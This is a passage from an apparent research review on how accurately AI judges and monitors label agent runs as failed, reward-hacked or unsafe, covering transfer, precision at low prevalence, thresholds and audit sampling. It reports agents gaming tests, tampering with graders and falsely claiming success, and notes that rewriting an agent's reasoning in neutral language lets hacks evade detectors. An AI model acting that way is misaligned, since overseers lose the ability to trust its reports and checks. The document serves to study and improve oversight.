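The self-labelling loop can improve the judge because one-token training also improves the model's judgements when it reasons. In a separate test, training Qwen3-8B on the cyber conversations raised its AUC with reasoning from 0.84 to 0.94, even though the training examples contained no reasoning. Over five rounds of self-labelling, the judge improved in every round and ended close in performance to one trained on the correct labels.

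If this works generally, a developer could save most of the cost of human labelling. But nothing in the loop corrects a mistake that the model makes consistently. For example, a model that treats every edit to a test file as tampering will mislabel legitimate edits in the first round and then train on those labels. Martin and Roger did not try the method on harder, more realistic data, where such mistakes are more likely. People would still have to label some runs, at least to check the result.

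### Why the results differ

The two studies differ most obviously in how similar the training data is to the test data. Requests for help with hacking have a lot in common with agents that secretly change security settings, including vocabulary, and Martin and Roger found that cyber harm, the closest domain they tried, transferred best. Insecure code and gamed code look alike, but the rule that separates good from bad is different for each. This may be the worst combination, because the judge treats the new code like the code it was trained on and applies the rule it learned in training, much as in sticking.

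How well a judge detects bad behaviour also depends on the kind of behaviour. An agent with a side task takes extra actions, which a judge can find by comparing the agent's actions with the request. Gaming a test often involves no extra actions. The agent's program meets the test's requirements, so the judge has to work out what the test was meant to check.

The prompts also differed. Martin and Roger spell out the criteria for each task, whereas Yang and colleagues ask for a "safety and integrity audit" in their basic prompt without defining misbehaviour. A judge trained on unsafe code cannot learn from that prompt that hard-coded answers now count as misbehaviour. It is unclear whether a precise definition of gaming would have prevented their judges' failure, but this would be easy to test.

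Martin and Roger also use a different measure, AUC, which isn't affected by how strict or lenient a judge is. The miss rate used in *AutoMonitor-Bench* depends heavily on this. Its fully trained judges became more precise and much stricter about what they flagged, so AUC might have shown an improvement on gaming where the miss rate shows worse performance.

The choice of measure cannot fully explain the differences in transfer, though. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) also trained on a single answer token with LoRA and measured AUC, but found weak transfer. They collected lies from open models, trained Gemma-3 models on half of the kinds of lie and tested them on the rest. AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds in the training data but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds. Even if the untrained models scored as low as 0.60 on the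 new kinds, the gain there was at most about 43% of the gain on the trained kinds, compared with Martin and Roger's 75%.

The lie detectors worked on new lies that were superficially similar to the ones they were trained on. A detector trained on models that falsely denied being able to handle text pictures also caught models that deliberately played chess badly, since in both cases the model pretends to lack an ability. Training on factual lies did not help with lies told in role-play. Adding more kinds of lie to the training data did not help either. Incorrect labels may explain some of the failures, because about a quarter of the labels changed when a stronger model reviewed them. The detectors also had to judge their own statements, and a model may have no access to the reason it gave an answer.

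Together, the three studies support a modest version of the proposal's second premise. A fine-tuned model is a good judge of the behaviour it was trained on and of closely similar behaviour. For any other behaviour, the developer needs labelled examples of it from the agent's own logs, at least enough to measure both error rates and set the threshold.

### A detector with 14 million parameters

A detector can be very small when its training and test data are similar. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained one with about 14 million parameters on a laptop in 15 hours. Their data came from *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 3,632 reward-hacking runs and 2,352 legitimate ones by three leading models in 331 command-line environments.

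The detector is a small network trained from scratch, not a fine-tuned language model. It turns each trajectory into a point on a sphere. Training moves two points further apart the more their trajectories differ on three yes-or-no facts: whether the agent earned the reward, whether it cheated and whether it had been told to cheat. A logistic regression then estimates the probability of cheating from the point's position.

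The small detector reached an AUC of 0.947 and GPT-5.4, working from written instructions, reached 0.951, but on different sets of test runs. On the 442 runs that both judged, the detector did better, with an AUC of 0.965. At a false alarm rate of 5%, it caught 91% of the hacks, while GPT-5.4 caught 71%. Belenky and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost per run at one cent for GPT-5.4 and a ten-thousandth of a cent for the detector. At those rates, labelling the Qwen Team's 125,528 sessions would cost about $1,300 with GPT-5.4 and 13 cents with the detector. A developer who labels a log once can probably afford either, so the saving matters more for constant monitoring.

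The detector depends heavily on what the agent writes about its own actions. Without that text, its AUC fell to 0.62, and a new detector trained only on commands and their output reached 0.76. Bercovich and colleagues report a much smaller drop for language-model judges, from 0.97 to 0.92, when the agent's reasoning is missing. Rewriting the reasoning in neutral language, with the commands unchanged, let 7 of 30 previously detected hacks escape. In one artificial sequence, swapping a single token raised the estimated probability of cheating from 0.3% to 88%.

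The data may also be flawed. The agents in the hacking runs had been told to cheat, so a language model rewrote their messages to remove references to this. The honest runs kept their original wording. The detector may therefore have learned in part to recognise rewritten text, which would also help to explain why it does so badly when the text is removed. Some of the runs labelled honest are also ones in which an agent told to cheat earned no reward. Belenky and colleagues treat these as refusals, but some could be failed attempts to cheat.

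Finally, all the runs come from three agent models, and nobody has tested the detector on other models or on agents that cheat without being told to. Instructions to cheat could affect when the evidence appears. More than half of the signal the detector used in hacking runs came from the first fifth of the run, where agents typically inspected the program that would grade them. In the runs that Zheng and colleagues studied, cheating typically began past the halfway point. An agent told to cheat has reason to look for a weakness immediately, whereas one that cheats only when the task proves too hard may leave little for this detector to find in the opening steps.

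## How accurate the labels are on real agent runs

Most tests of judges on agent runs use *prompted* judges, which are general models given written instructions. Only a few include the fine-tuned judges that the proposal requires. Depending on the test, the judge has to decide whether the agent failed, gamed the task or leaked data. Several tests count success as the positive result, but the miss and false alarm rates below always refer to flagging bad runs.

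### Failed runs on websites and phones

For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 runs in which four models operated websites, for instance to shop or update a work schedule. An expert labelled each run for success, side effects and repetition. When two experts labelled the same runs, they agreed about success 89.3% of the time. Twelve prompted judges then assessed the runs, usually from the agent's actions, its written reasoning and the final page.

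The best judge used GPT-4o. It wrongly flagged 17% of the successful runs, and 30% of the runs it passed had failed. No other judge had a lower failure rate among the runs it passed. A developer who used it to filter these runs and trained a model on the rest would still be training the model partly on failures.

Benchmarks usually decide success by fixed rules, such as looking for an exact answer. The set of runs that passed these rules was cleaner, with 16% failures, but the rules also rejected 44% of the successful runs. One rule required the answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the park. A judge trained on rule-based labels would learn to flag correct answers with unexpected wording.

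The label closest to harm was side effects, meaning unnecessary actions that could have unintended consequences. GPT-4o mini caught at most 76% of the runs with side effects, and only about 7% of its flags were correct. The published figures are consistent with 72 such runs among the 1,106 in the test set, or 6.5%, so its flags were hardly more accurate than flagging runs at random. For repetition, between 78% and 93% of the same model's flags were correct, but it missed 41% to 83% of the repetitive runs, depending on what it saw of the page.

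Newer models label runs more accurately, at least on phones. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) gathered 931 runs in 59 Android apps, 492 successful and 439 failed. Two to four people labelled each run and settled disagreements by discussion. The team then tested 30 prompted judges, pairing each of six judging methods with each of five models. The judges' accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%.

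The most accurate judge used one of the simplest methods, in which Gemini 3 Flash read the list of actions and up to 48 screenshots. The other three judges in the table all use a method from the SPA-Bench benchmark, which shows the judge every screenshot with the agent's taps marked. The error rates are calculated from the published scores.

| Method and model | Accuracy | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
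|---|---|---|---|
| Simple method, Gemini 3 Flash | 90.9% | 15.3% | 3.7% |
| SPA-Bench method, GPT-5-mini | 90.6% | 14.9% | 4.5% |
| SPA-Bench method, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.7% | 8.3% | 21.5% |
| SPA-Bench method, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 80.1% | 40.2% | 1.8% |

The choice of model therefore affects the kind of error as well as the number. Labelling with Qwen would leave two in five failed runs among the good examples, while labelling with Claude would put a fifth of the successful runs among the negative demonstrations used in avoidance training.

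Wang and colleagues examined the runs that at least four of five methods got wrong to find the causes of the errors. Qwen had 78 such runs, nearly all misses, often because it overlooked a condition such as "nearest" or accepted a half-finished task. GPT-5-mini had 48, mostly false alarms, most often because it relied on the last screenshot when the agent had finished the task earlier. Only 22 runs were on both lists, so combining judges built on different models might remove many of these errors.

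A threshold based on vote counts works better than one based on a judge's stated confidence, because the simple method's judges rated at least 95% of their verdicts as high confidence. When GPT-5-mini passed runs that at least three of the six methods called a success, 10% of the passed runs were failures and it flagged 7% of the successful runs. Requiring five votes reduced the share of failures among passed runs to 5%, but GPT-5-mini then flagged 33% of the successful runs.

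### Judges that accept the agent's account

Some of the GPT-4o judge's errors on web runs came from accepting what the agent wrote about its own actions. In one run, the agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run. In another, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent put it in the basket and stopped, but the judge described it as purchased.

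*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines the same problem in 11,755 runs from two benchmarks, looking for agents that report success when the state of the environment shows failure. Prompted judges were poor at catching these false reports. A far simpler method, a linear classifier trained on labelled examples, found four to eight times as many for the same amount of human review. The classifier represents each run by the words in it and gives common words less weight. Its AUC on new tasks was 0.83 in one benchmark and 0.95 in the other, and fine-tuned neural models did no better.

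This is good evidence for training on labelled runs from one's own environment. It is weaker evidence that the trained classifier detects failure, since a word-based method may mostly pick up how a particular agent phrases its false claims. A classifier that relies on phrasing could stop working when the developer changes the agent.

### Obvious hacks and long runs

Reward hacking should be harder to recognise than failure because the result can look like a success. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined eleven public reward-hacking datasets into 92,761 rows. It tested six prompted models on 5,021 examples, about half of them hacks, from six of the datasets. Each model read the task and the response, including any tool calls and reasoning, and gave a probability of hacking. A probability of 50% or more counted as a flag.

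Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small and cheap model, was right 93.4% of the time and wrongly flagged 2.2% of the honest examples, which implies a miss rate of about 11%. The weakest model, GPT-5 Nano, wrongly flagged 35% of the honest examples.

Accuracy differed widely between the sources in this average. Two of the datasets, MALT and TRACE, contain long runs in which agents use tools, while the other four consist mainly of short coding and writing tasks. Gemini was right on 95.9% of the short tasks but only 82.5% of the long runs. The published figures imply that it missed about 6% of the hacks in the short tasks and about a third of those in the long runs, with few false alarms in either. The other three strong models tested on all six sources were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on the long runs than on the short tasks.

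Length may not be the only cause. Quan and colleagues point out that the sources also differ in the kinds of hack they contain, how the hacks were provoked and how they were labelled. Their test excludes runs longer than 32,000 tokens, which removed 153 of the 572 examples from MALT, so accuracy on complete agent logs could be lower still.

Accuracy also seems to depend on how explicit the behaviour is. The same four models were right on at least 98% of examples of reward tampering, where an agent rewrites the code that checks its answer and the edit is visible in the record. Accuracy was 79% to 92% for other ways of gaming an evaluation, such as hard-coding answers. It was lowest, at 54% to 72%, for manipulating the surrounding environment, though there were at most 43 examples.

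Prompted judges show a similar pattern when compared with human labels of coding agents. In *SWE-Misbehavior* (2026), three annotators labelled each of 200 instances, and the majority vote set the final label. The judges agreed well with these labels on specific violations, such as damaging the environment or exhausting its resources. They did worse at judging whether the agent had followed its instructions, which requires tracking every action in a long log.

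Two model judges can agree and both be wrong, so their agreement can't replace a check against human labels. In *BaitBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 gave the same verdict on 93.6% of runs of machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts. People then labelled 31 runs chosen for their difficulty. The two models agreed on 23 of the clear cases, and both were wrong on five of those. The sample is too small and too selective to give an error rate for the whole set.

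### Comparing several runs at once

Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), who created TRACE, reported much lower scores on it than *RH-Detect* did. For their paper, *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, they had Claude Opus 4.5 write 517 realistic coding runs, 268 with hacks and 249 without, and software engineers checked the runs. Their best prompted judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it read each run alone and 63% when it read runs in groups.

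These percentages are not the share of hacks caught. They are macro-F1 scores, the measure used earlier for OSWorld-Pro, and average the F1 for hacks and for honest runs:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Recall is the share of a class that the judge identifies, so recall on hacks is one minus the miss rate. A coin toss would score about 50% on this dataset. A judge that rarely flags anything can score lower. Claude Opus 4.5 came close to this. Every run it flagged was a hack, but it missed most hacks.

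The results of *RH-Detect* count against Deshpande and colleagues' argument that judges need other runs for comparison because their accuracy is limited when they read runs one at a time. In *RH-Detect*, judges read the same 517 TRACE runs one at a time. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's combined accuracy on MALT and TRACE means that it was right on at least 68% of TRACE, even if it judged every MALT run correctly. That corresponds to a macro-F1 of at least 63%, as good as GPT-5.2's when it read runs in groups. The low scores for single runs may therefore be due more to the prompt, or to the judge's threshold for flagging a run, than to the lack of comparisons.

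Showing a model several runs at once may still help when the prompt stays the same. All the models improved when they read five runs together instead of one, and they did better when 90% of the runs in the group were honest than when 25% were. This suits offline learning, because most logged runs are probably honest and the developer can show the judge as many as fit.

The judges also often took a user's acceptance of the agent's work as evidence that nothing was wrong, a mistake similar to accepting the agent's own account. They were similarly lenient when the agent openly described the weakness of its solution. Users' thanks would therefore be a risky source of labels for reward hacking.

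### What the judge can see

Bercovich and colleagues tested how much a judge depends on the agent's reasoning. They gave a prompted GPT-5.4 three versions of the hacking runs in *Terminal Wrench* and compared its scores with those for the honest runs. The table shows the share of hacking runs caught at a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of the honest runs.

| Version of the hacking runs | Hacks caught |
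|---|---|
| Full record | 82% |
| Reasoning rewritten to remove mentions of hacking | 62% |
| Actions and their results only | 44% |

The miss rate at this threshold therefore more than tripled, from 18% to 56%, even though the AUC fell only slightly.

The figures at either end of the table don't apply directly to an ordinary log. Belenky and colleagues warn that the agents' reasoning in the full records still refers to their instructions to cheat, so 82% is probably too high for an agent that cheats unprompted. The honest runs seem to include reasoning in all three comparisons, because their average score never changes. If a log contained no reasoning at all, the honest runs would look different too, and the threshold would have to change.

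Removing the agent's reasoning had a smaller effect in *RH-Detect*. It lowered the AUC of Qwen 3.5 Flash from 0.977 to 0.950 but raised that of the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B from 0.779 to 0.849, perhaps because the small model is more easily distracted or persuaded by what the agent writes. On phone tasks, adding the agent's reasoning to the screenshots raised GPT-5-mini's score by less than two percentage points, presumably because the screen already shows most of what happened.

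A judge that can inspect the environment can rely less on the agent's account. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AJ-Bench* on 516 runs covering web research, files and databases, and office software. For web research, a prompted judge could run its own searches. For the other runs, they replayed the agent's actions to restore the final state, which the judge could examine with tools. With this access, average F1 for identifying successful runs rose from 59 to 72 for GPT-5-mini and from 64 to 77 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

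A judge that called everything a success would score 67 on a balanced set, so the tools made two nearly useless judges moderately good. More reasoning effort did not reliably help. These results fit the test by Zheng and colleagues, in which even Claude Opus 5, a much newer model, did no better than chance when it had little evidence beyond the trajectory.

This remedy is not always possible in offline learning. A developer can restore a database from a stored copy and the list of actions, but cannot return a live website to the state it was in last month. Developers therefore have to decide before the runs to keep what the judge will need.

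### Judging one step at a time

In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) describe an agent that reads customer records, saves them to a working file and then emails them outside the company. Each action can look reasonable on its own. They ran Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office tasks and tested monitors on 72 of the runs, 38 with a violation and 34 without.

A prompted Claude Haiku that judged each action separately caught 20 of the 38 violating runs (52.6%) and wrongly flagged 13 of the 34 safe ones (38.2%). When it was also given the three most recent actions, it caught 22 (57.9%) and wrongly flagged 16 (47.1%). Dhodapkar and Pishori conclude that context made the judge more likely to flag a run but no better at telling violating runs from safe ones, though differences of two or three runs are too small to establish that.

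The high false alarm rate is partly due to the number of steps. A run is flagged if any of its steps is flagged, so by the formula given earlier, a judge that wrongly flags 6% of safe steps will flag 38% of safe runs that last eight steps, about the average length here.

The labels are a more serious problem. Fixed rules assigned 85% of them, based on which tool the agent used and how sensitive the files were. The rules could not take the email's text into account, so a run could still be labelled a violation even if the agent removed all the personal data before sending. A judge that passed the run because the data was gone would then be marked wrong.

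The labels also depend heavily on the type of task. In the full set of 357 runs, all 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs had violations, compared with 6 of the other 157. Flagging every communication and data-handling run without reading it would have caught 97% of the violations, with a false alarm rate of 12%. Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor, a statistical model that is given the type of task, did about as well on the test runs, catching 94.7% of violations with a false alarm rate of 11.8%.

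A judge labelling stored logs can read the whole run, so the *SafetyDrift* figures probably understate what it could do. But when Wang and colleagues tested judges for OSWorld-Pro, where runs can last hundreds of steps, several models returned errors because the input had too many images or was too long. Shrinking the images to fit more in can also lower accuracy. For runs on phones, 192 tiny screenshots gave lower accuracy than 12 larger ones with the same total number of pixels.

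### Fine-tuned judges on unfamiliar runs

The phone benchmark included one fine-tuned judge, WebJudge-7B, which was trained on web runs. It labelled 76.3% of the phone runs correctly, slightly fewer than the worst of the 30 prompted judges. Its accuracy and precision imply that it missed about 42% of the failed runs and wrongly flagged about 7% of the successful ones.

The same judging procedure reached 87.6% with GPT-5-mini, which is a more capable model and had a prompt with wording adapted to phones. WebJudge-7B kept its original web prompts. Nobody tested the 7B model without its fine-tuning, so it is unclear from this comparison whether training on web runs helped or hurt.

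*RH-Detect* provides a cleaner comparison. Quan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on a single answer token, each time holding out one dataset for testing. The table gives the AUC before and after fine-tuning, averaged over three training runs.

| Dataset left out of training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown-Code (arithmetic puzzles with an editable checker) | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Jozdien (code and literary questions) | 0.745 | 0.984 |
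| Matonski (computing tasks with exposed answers) | 0.977 | 0.982 |
| MALT (long agent runs) | 0.881 | 0.937 |
| TRACE (long coding runs) | 0.716 | 0.742 |
| School of Reward Hacks (short tasks with a flawed score) | 0.869 | 0.729 |
| Average | 0.859 | 0.895 |

Fine-tuning improved results on five of the six datasets not used in training, though only slightly on TRACE, and made them much worse on School of Reward Hacks. On test examples from the training datasets, the AUC was 0.997. A developer who tests a judge only on familiar data could therefore expect near-perfect labels and get much less accurate ones on a new kind of run. AutoMonitor-Bench also found weak transfer to specification gaming.

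On TRACE, the judge's ranking improved, as measured by AUC, but its accuracy at the fixed threshold fell from 57.6% to 56.7%, and it became much more confident in its mistakes.

On average, the fine-tuned 4B model still ranked runs from unfamiliar sources less well than the best prompted models, which had AUCs of 0.94 to 0.95 across the same six datasets. For a new kind of run with no labels, a strong prompted model seems safer. These tests don't cover the case closest to the proposal, which is fine-tuning a leading model on labelled runs from one agent and then measuring it on later runs from that agent.

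### Judge accuracy and the trained agent

Wang and colleagues also checked whether a more accurate judge produces a better agent. They trained a phone agent four times by reinforcement learning, changing only whether the reward came from the benchmark's own rules or from one of three prompted judges. The last column gives the agent's best success rate on the easier tasks.

| Source of reward | Accuracy | Failures among passed runs | False alarm rate | Agent's success rate |
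|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's rules | 94.6% | 1.4% | 12.8% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 13.1% | 6.4% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 6.3% | 24.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 19.8% | 6.4% | 39.9% |

The agents rank in the same order as the judges used to train them, but the rules had an advantage because they were also used to measure the final success rates. The agent trained with GPT-5.2 did slightly better than the one trained with Qwen, although the two judges were equally accurate. This would fit the idea that rewarding failures does more damage than rejecting successes, but the difference disappeared on the full set of tasks at the end of training, when both agents succeeded 25.9% of the time.

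Four training conditions are too few to establish a general rule. The agent also kept collecting new runs as it learned, so the result may not hold for offline learning.

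## How many flagged trajectories are really undesirable

A judge's error rates do not settle how pure its flagged set is, because that also depends on prevalence. Let q be the prevalence, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate. The judge correctly flags a share q(1 − m) of all runs and wrongly flags a share (1 − q)f, so

precision = q(1 − m) / [q(1 − m) + (1 − q)f]

Suppose a log contains 10,000 runs, of which 500 are undesirable. Suppose also that the judge misses 10% of the undesirable runs and falsely flags 5% of the rest. It then flags 450 undesirable runs and 475 acceptable ones, so 49% of the 925 flagged runs are undesirable. The 9,075 unflagged runs contain 50 undesirable ones, or 0.6%.

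Filtering on these labels therefore leaves a nearly clean set to imitate, but half of the negative demonstrations they supply for avoidance training are acceptable trajectories. Because 95% of the log was already acceptable, even a poor judge would have left a fairly clean unflagged set, whereas the purity of the flagged set depends entirely on the judge's accuracy.

Dividing correct flags by false alarms shows what would improve it:

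precision / (1 − precision) = [q / (1 − q)] · [(1 − m) / f]

Here the first factor is 1/19 and the second is 0.90 / 0.05, or 18. A judge that caught every undesirable run, with the same false alarm rate, would raise the second factor only to 20 and precision to 51%. For a precision of 90%, the left side has to be 9, so the second factor must be 171. At the same miss rate, that requires a false alarm rate of about 0.5%, or 50 false alarms instead of 475. With the error rates that Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had in *RH-Detect*, precision in this log would be 68%.

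A model that catches more bad cases can have lower precision. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of language models that check academic citations, calculates their precision if 2% of citations were bad. Two DeepSeek models caught at least 89% of the bad citations, but under 3% of their flags would be correct at that rate. For GPT-5.1, 4.0% would be correct, so 24 of every 25 flags would be false alarms.

Labelling single steps makes the problem worse, because bad steps are rare even in bad runs. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes 169 reward-hacking runs by research agents, and in most of them the developers had inserted the hacks. The median number of commands per run was 264, the median number of hacking commands was one, and the median share of hacking commands was 0.6%. At that prevalence, a judge with the error rates in the example would be right about only one flagged command in ten.

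### Why balanced tests look better

If a developer tests the same judge on 500 undesirable and 500 acceptable runs, it flags 450 of the undesirable runs and 25 of the acceptable ones, so its precision is 95%. AUC does not depend on prevalence, so it also fails to show that precision is lower when undesirable runs are rarer.

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) reviewed eleven evaluations of systems for detecting compromised or abnormal agent runs. In test sets that contained both normal and bad runs, 16% to 86% were bad, and no evaluation varied that share. One of the simple detectors that Abbasi et al. trained had an AUC of 0.879, but if 2% of runs were hijacked, only 7.6% of its flags would be correct.

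The best measured case comes from finance. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) examines a fixed rule that detects economic announcements from sudden moves in share-index futures, and checks every detection against an official calendar. On the first Fridays of each month, 82% of the candidate dates were real announcements and 9% of the detections were false, while on business days 6 to 16, 10.5% were real and 82% of the detections were false. The rule flagged a similar share of the dates without announcements in both sets, 11 of 36 on the Fridays and 487 of about 1,404 on the business days. Averaging its precision on the Fridays and on a third set with no false candidates would have predicted 95.5% precision on the business days, where it was actually 18.3%.

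A detector's false alarm rate can change from one log of agent runs to another, because some acceptable runs are harder to recognise than others. The detector that Abbasi and colleagues trained wrongly flagged 12% of ordinary acceptable runs but 39% of "hard negatives", the benchmark's more difficult acceptable runs. At a prevalence of 2%, its precision would be 11.7% if all the acceptable runs were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard. Huang and colleagues' conclusion that a detector's error rates carry over to new data, though its precision does not, is therefore too optimistic for agent runs. A developer has to measure the false alarm rate on acceptable runs from the log in question.

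### Leaving doubtful runs out

A developer can use two thresholds and leave the runs that score between them out of training. The flagged set then contains only runs that score above the higher threshold, and the unflagged set contains only runs that score below the lower one. The table continues the example with invented but plausible counts.

| Group | Undesirable | Acceptable | Share undesirable |
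|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 30 | 91% |
| Left out | 180 | 920 | 16% |
| Unflagged | 20 | 8,550 | 0.2% |

Both sets are now cleaner, but 1,100 runs go unused, including more than a third of the undesirable ones. The unused undesirable runs are probably the subtler cases, so the remaining negative demonstrations will mostly be of blatant misbehaviour.

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces refusing to classify doubtful cases to work by Chow in 1970, which weighs the loss from an error against the loss from leaving a case undecided. Let p be the probability that a run is undesirable. Flagging the run has an expected loss of (1 − p) times the loss from a false alarm. Not flagging it has an expected loss of p times the loss from a miss. If both exceed the loss from leaving the run out, the developer should leave it out. For example, if a false alarm is ten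 times as bad as leaving a run out and a miss is five times as bad, the developer should flag runs with p above 90%, leave those with p below 20% unflagged, and leave out the runs in between.

The rule only works if p is right, and a judge trained on equal numbers of good and bad runs will overstate p. Its probabilities are based on a prevalence of 50%, so the developer has to multiply its odds by q / (1 − q). Suppose the judge gives a run a 90% chance of being undesirable, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 5% of the log is undesirable (q = 0.05), the corrected odds are 9 to 19, a probability of 32%.

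Developers can also set thresholds directly from human labels. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses a labelled sample to set how uncertain a judge can be before it withholds a verdict, so that its error rate on the remaining cases stays below a chosen limit. The judge first searches the web for more evidence, and people review the cases that are still doubtful. For rare behaviour, the flagged set needs a separate limit, because a limit on the overall error rate offers little protection. In the example, a judge that flagged nothing would be wrong only 5% of the time.

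A small labelled sample can also make a threshold look safer than it is. *Learning What to Skip* (2026) addresses a different problem, deciding which steps a team of agents can skip. It accepts a threshold only if the upper end of the confidence interval for the threshold's error rate is below the limit. It can require this separately for each source of data, and if no threshold qualifies, the agents do not skip the step. The equivalent here would be to give up avoidance training when no threshold produces a flagged set in which enough of the trajectories are really undesirable.

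A threshold chosen on one kind of run may work poorly on another. In tests by Abbasi and colleagues, one detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of acceptable runs on familiar tasks, but between 4.6% and 10.6% in three unfamiliar domains at the same threshold.

### A second reading of the flagged set

A second judge that reads only the flagged runs has an easier task than the first, because about half of the runs it reads are undesirable. If it kept 90% of the undesirable runs in the example and 10% of the false alarms, precision would rise from 49% to about 90%. This assumes that the two judges' mistakes are unrelated. That is doubtful, because whatever misled the first judge may also mislead the second.

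In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to search 20,574 real coding sessions for episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent did. The model flagged 29,896 episodes. In a second pass, it checked each one against the quoted evidence and kept 53.9% of them. Two experts then read a random sample of 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% to be genuine. If the second pass discarded only false alarms, about 50% of the episodes first flagged were genuine.

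The first pass made two kinds of mistake. It flagged behaviour that failed its own standard even though the developer had not complained, and it counted problems against the agent when they depended on files or actions missing from the log. A second reading can catch the first kind by checking whether the developer complained, but it cannot recover the missing files or actions.

People can do the second reading instead. For *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, language models read every run, and the developers checked by hand each exploit they counted against the commands, the instructions and the grader. They did not count eleven borderline cases, such as a brief edit to a local build script, but listed them separately.

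Reading every flagged run is often affordable when the behaviour is rare. *MAADBench* estimates a cost of $9.20 per run for Who&When. At that rate, reading the 925 flagged runs would cost about $8,500, compared with $92,000 for the whole log. This would remove nearly all the false alarms but find none of the 50 undesirable runs that weren't flagged.

### Checking a random sample

A developer who cannot read every flagged run can read a random sample from each set. A small sample is enough for the flagged set, where the error rate is large. If 49% of 200 sampled runs are undesirable, the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points. Tang and colleagues found 93% in a sample of the same size, which gives a 95% interval of 89% to 96%.

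The unflagged set needs a much larger sample. With the example's 0.6% of undesirable runs, a sample of 200 would contain about one, and there is a one in three chance that it would contain none. Finding none is only weak evidence. If the true error rate is e, the probability of a clean sample of n runs is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

e ≈ 3 / n

Finding no errors in 200 runs shows, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 1.5%. Lowering that limit to 0.5% takes 600 runs with no errors. Estimating a rate near 0.6% to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 5,300 runs from a very large log, or about 3,300 from a set of 9,075.

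The same arithmetic applies to the false alarm rate. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors flagged none of 825 acceptable runs, but that result is still consistent with a true rate of about 0.4%. A test with 100 acceptable runs is too small to show that a judge meets the 0.5% requirement.

The developer can work more efficiently by reading more of the runs that score just below the threshold, where misses are likely to be concentrated, and then weighting the results to match the whole set. The sample still has to include some of the lowest-scoring runs, because otherwise the developer would not find the misses the judge was confident about.

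The samples also help to estimate prevalence, which the developer usually does not know. If the judge flags a share F of the log, then

q = (F − f) / (1 − m − f)

In the example, this is (9.25% − 5%) / 85%, or 5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this kind of correction, with a confidence interval and with error rates taken from cases that both people and the judge have labelled. The interval matters because small errors in f have large effects. Estimating the false alarm rate at 4% would give a prevalence of 6.1%, and estimating it at 6% would give 3.9%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected figures become unstable when the judge is weak. A weak judge brings the formula's denominator close to zero.

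### The CUA-Universe audit

In *CUA-Universe*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited both the runs a judge accepted and those it rejected. They collected runs of agents using 16 desktop applications, and a prompted GPT-5.4 scored each run from 0 to 1. Runs that scored at least 0.75 became training data, so this is filtering as defined here. Three annotators who did not know the scores then labelled 30 accepted and 30 rejected runs for each application.

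| | Full success | Partial success | Failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 475 | 5 | 0 | 480 |
| Rejected | 25 | 406 | 49 | 480 |

About 1% of the accepted runs did not fully succeed. The paper treats this as an upper limit on the errors in the training data, but it is an estimate from 480 runs, and the true figure could be as high as 2.4%. For a single application, the error rate could be as high as 10% even if 30 accepted runs contain no errors.

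The rejected set was clean too, with 95% of its runs falling short of full success. (The paper calls the other 5.2% a false negative rate, but it is a share of the rejected runs, not of the successful ones.) The flagged set in the example was half wrong because undesirable runs were much rarer there. Here the judge accepted about 53% of all runs, so nearly half fell short. Weighting the audit by that share implies that the judge missed about 1.2% of the undesirable runs and wrongly flagged about 4.5% of the successful ones. With the same error rates, its precision would be about 54% in a log where only 5% of runs were undesirable.

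The judge also rejects runs for incomplete work, not for harm. Only 49 of the 480 rejected runs were outright failures, and 406 had done part of the task correctly. Nobody labelled side effects or cheating, so the full successes could include runs that finished the task by harmful means. The audit is good evidence for using the judge to filter out incomplete work, but it does not show that the rejected runs would make good negative demonstrations.

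### Ranking the flags by likely error

*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method meant to find false alarms in a flagged set without labels for the flagged runs. Across four combinations of a benchmark and a small safety model that monitors agents, between 39% and 58% of the flagged runs were safe. The monitors' scores did not separate the safe flagged runs from the unsafe ones, so a stricter threshold would not have helped much.

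*Positive-unlabelled learning* trains a classifier from known examples of one class and an unlabelled mixture of both classes. Here the known examples are 40 unflagged runs that people have verified as safe, and the mixture is the flagged set. The method assumes that the verified runs are informative about the safe runs the monitor wrongly flagged. That is questionable, because the two groups differ in whether the monitor flagged them. A classifier that learned only to tell the 40 runs from the flagged ones would reproduce the monitor's mistakes.

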